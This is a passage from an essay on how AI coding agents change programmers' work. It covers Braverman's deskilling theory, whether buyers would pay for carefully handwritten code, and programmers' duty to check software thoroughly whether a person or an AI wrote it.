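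Programmers' work has mostly changed in the opposite way to what Braverman described. He expected managers to keep planning and inspection for a select few, while coders translated other people's plans. Agents are best at that translation, and the programmers who remain do more of the planning and inspection. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a survey in which 82 percent of developers spent less time writing code, and the work had shifted towards checking it.

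This could change if AI also learns to plan. A programmer writing in *Grief of craftsman* (2026) considers the usual advice to become a software architect, and asks why a future AI couldn't do that job too if it were given the budget, the legal constraints and records of past failures. "Deskilling" would then be the wrong word, because Braverman's coders still had work, though it was duller than that of the craftsmen before them.

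The deskilling theory also doesn't easily explain why programmers took up AI so willingly. Dash's explanation is that programmers have shared code freely for half a century, their tools have always automated part of the job, and many see themselves as future founders with more in common with management than with other workers. The last reason fits Kraft's earlier astonishment at how readily programmers accepted their managers' point of view.

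Some of this willingness is less voluntary than it looks. The grant-funded maintainer points out that nobody forbids programmers to write code by hand, but the market penalises them if they are slower than colleagues who use AI. Yet the maintainer, who has no boss, also uses AI, and admits that any community, capitalist or not, would have to decide what to do about the difference in speed. Employers can use AI to control programmers by setting the pace of their work and monitoring it, but they did not have to force it on programmers who were glad to be rid of boilerplate.

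### Would anyone pay for handmade code?

Factories took most of the furniture trade, but people still commission handmade chairs, and in *The Death of the Software Craftsman* Copeland hopes careful programmers will find a similar market. The first chapter of Sennett's book opens with this competition, in a carpenter's shop with a furniture factory down the road.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, because the owner of a handmade chair can see the joints, feel the finish and show it to guests, but a handmade program might look the same on screen as one written entirely by an agent. Copeland also mentions that the Cheesecake Factory, a restaurant chain, cooks almost all its food from scratch, but its customers can taste the difference.

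Software has an advantage over handmade furniture because many buyers can share the cost of careful work. If a chair takes 50 hours to make, one buyer has to pay for all 50. If careful work adds 500 hours to a program at $100 an hour, and 100,000 people buy it, the extra cost is 50 cents each. Handmade software therefore doesn't have to be a luxury, as long as enough buyers notice an improvement they consider worth 50 cents.

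Users may notice speed, reliability or ease of use. Lawson tried to make Pinafore a perfect web application, with no compromises on performance, accessibility or security, and it ran well even on KaiOS, an operating system for basic phones. One admirer still uses it instead of later versions by other people, partly out of sentiment. But affection for an open-source app doesn't prove that people would pay for one, and Lawson himself thinks that enough agents, working on a small program with automatic performance tests, could build something similar. If they did, people would pay extra for the app's quality, not because a person wrote it.

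Some buyers pay extra for a chair simply because a person made it, but that seems less likely for code. In the blog post *Don't call yourself an artisanal programmer*, purplesyringa (2026) observes that many gamers who hate AI art don't object to AI code. This is an impression, not a survey finding, but it seems plausible because players spend hours looking at the art and never see the code.

The best prospects for selling carefully written code are buyers who see the code. A firm that builds another company's component into its own product can inspect the code, and may pay more if its staff can understand and repair it. Grant-makers who support open-source maintainers could also choose to fund careful work, as patrons have long funded art. Neither market is likely to employ many of the world's programmers.

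Skilled people can also charge for whatever AI does badly. Copeland expects firms to pay a high price for a real programmer to find out what is wrong with a vibe-coded mess. *Grief of craftsman* suggests work with unclear requirements, or work that involves connecting a company's private systems in unusual ways. A furniture maker can learn the trade once and rely on the difference between a handmade chair and a flat-pack one, but Copeland warns that a software craftsman has to keep using AI to find out what it still does badly, because that changes so often. Customers in this market would pay for a working result and would not mind if the craftsman used an agent to produce it.

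### What programmers owe their users

Comparing programmers to furniture makers can make care sound like a matter of taste. Purplesyringa objects to the word "artisanal" for this reason. People commonly use it for programmers who refuse AI and contrast them with "engineers" who care about the end result, which implies that the first group writes code for pleasure. Purplesyringa refuses AI for the sake of the result, believing that tests and AI reviews can make code 99 percent right and that only close contact with the details can supply the rest. In this view, care and precision define engineering, so the programmers who take the most care should still be called engineers.

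This is a fair complaint about status. If "engineer" comes to mean someone who directs AI, a person who spends an extra day making sure that a program can't lose data will look like a hobbyist. Purplesyringa proposes "AI-free software engineering" and "AI-assisted coding" instead, but these terms only reverse the bias by reserving "engineering" for work done without AI.

The claim that care requires writing by hand is weaker, but it has some merit. In *The Troubled Craftsman* (2017), an extract from his book, Sennett quotes a young architect who found that drawing a site by hand fixed it in her mind, which design software did not do. Programmers who write code by hand probably learn it in the same way, and notice problems that tests miss. *Grief of craftsman* describes code by Claude that searched a whole table again for every item in it. The answers were right, so a small test would pass.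 But with ten times as many items, the program would do about a hundred times as much work, while a better version would do ten times as much.

But a programmer can also find that fault by measuring the program under a realistic load, and handwritten code has faults too, including the memory leaks in Bun. Even the rules for aircraft software let an agent write the code if people verify it. Users are owed a program that someone has checked as thoroughly as the risk demands, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

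That duty is different from love of the craft, and either can exist without the other. Sennett's example is Robert Oppenheimer, a committed craftsman who "pushed his technical skills to the limit" to build the best atomic bomb he could. In the flight-delay program, a craftsman may take pride in the named lateness threshold, but passengers don't care about the name and need the alert to be right. A programmer who finds code boring but tests the alerts properly has treated passengers better than one who polishes the code but never checks whether the texts arrive. Sennett also warns that obsessing over perfection can spoil the work.

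The duty of care also doesn't shrink when programming skill gets cheaper. A badly paid bus driver owes passengers the same care as a well-paid one. If AI halved programmers' wages, a wrong dose from a medical device would hurt the patient just as much, and whoever released the software would have the same reason to check it. Lower prices could even strengthen the duty, because a firm that can test its program cheaply has less excuse not to test it.

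Programmers can't always meet this duty alone. The Danish employees who worried about answering for AI-written code needed time to work out what it did before they could stand behind it. Alami and colleagues recommend that companies treat checking as real work, settle who is responsible for what, and stop tying expectations about AI use to measurements of individuals. Kraft saw the risk in relying on programmers' consciences. He wrote that schoolteachers took professionalism to mean doing a good job, while their administrators took it to mean that teachers should reject unions and do as they were told. A firm uses the word in the administrators' sense when it tells programmers to take professional responsibility for every change but sets a quota that leaves no time to read the changes.
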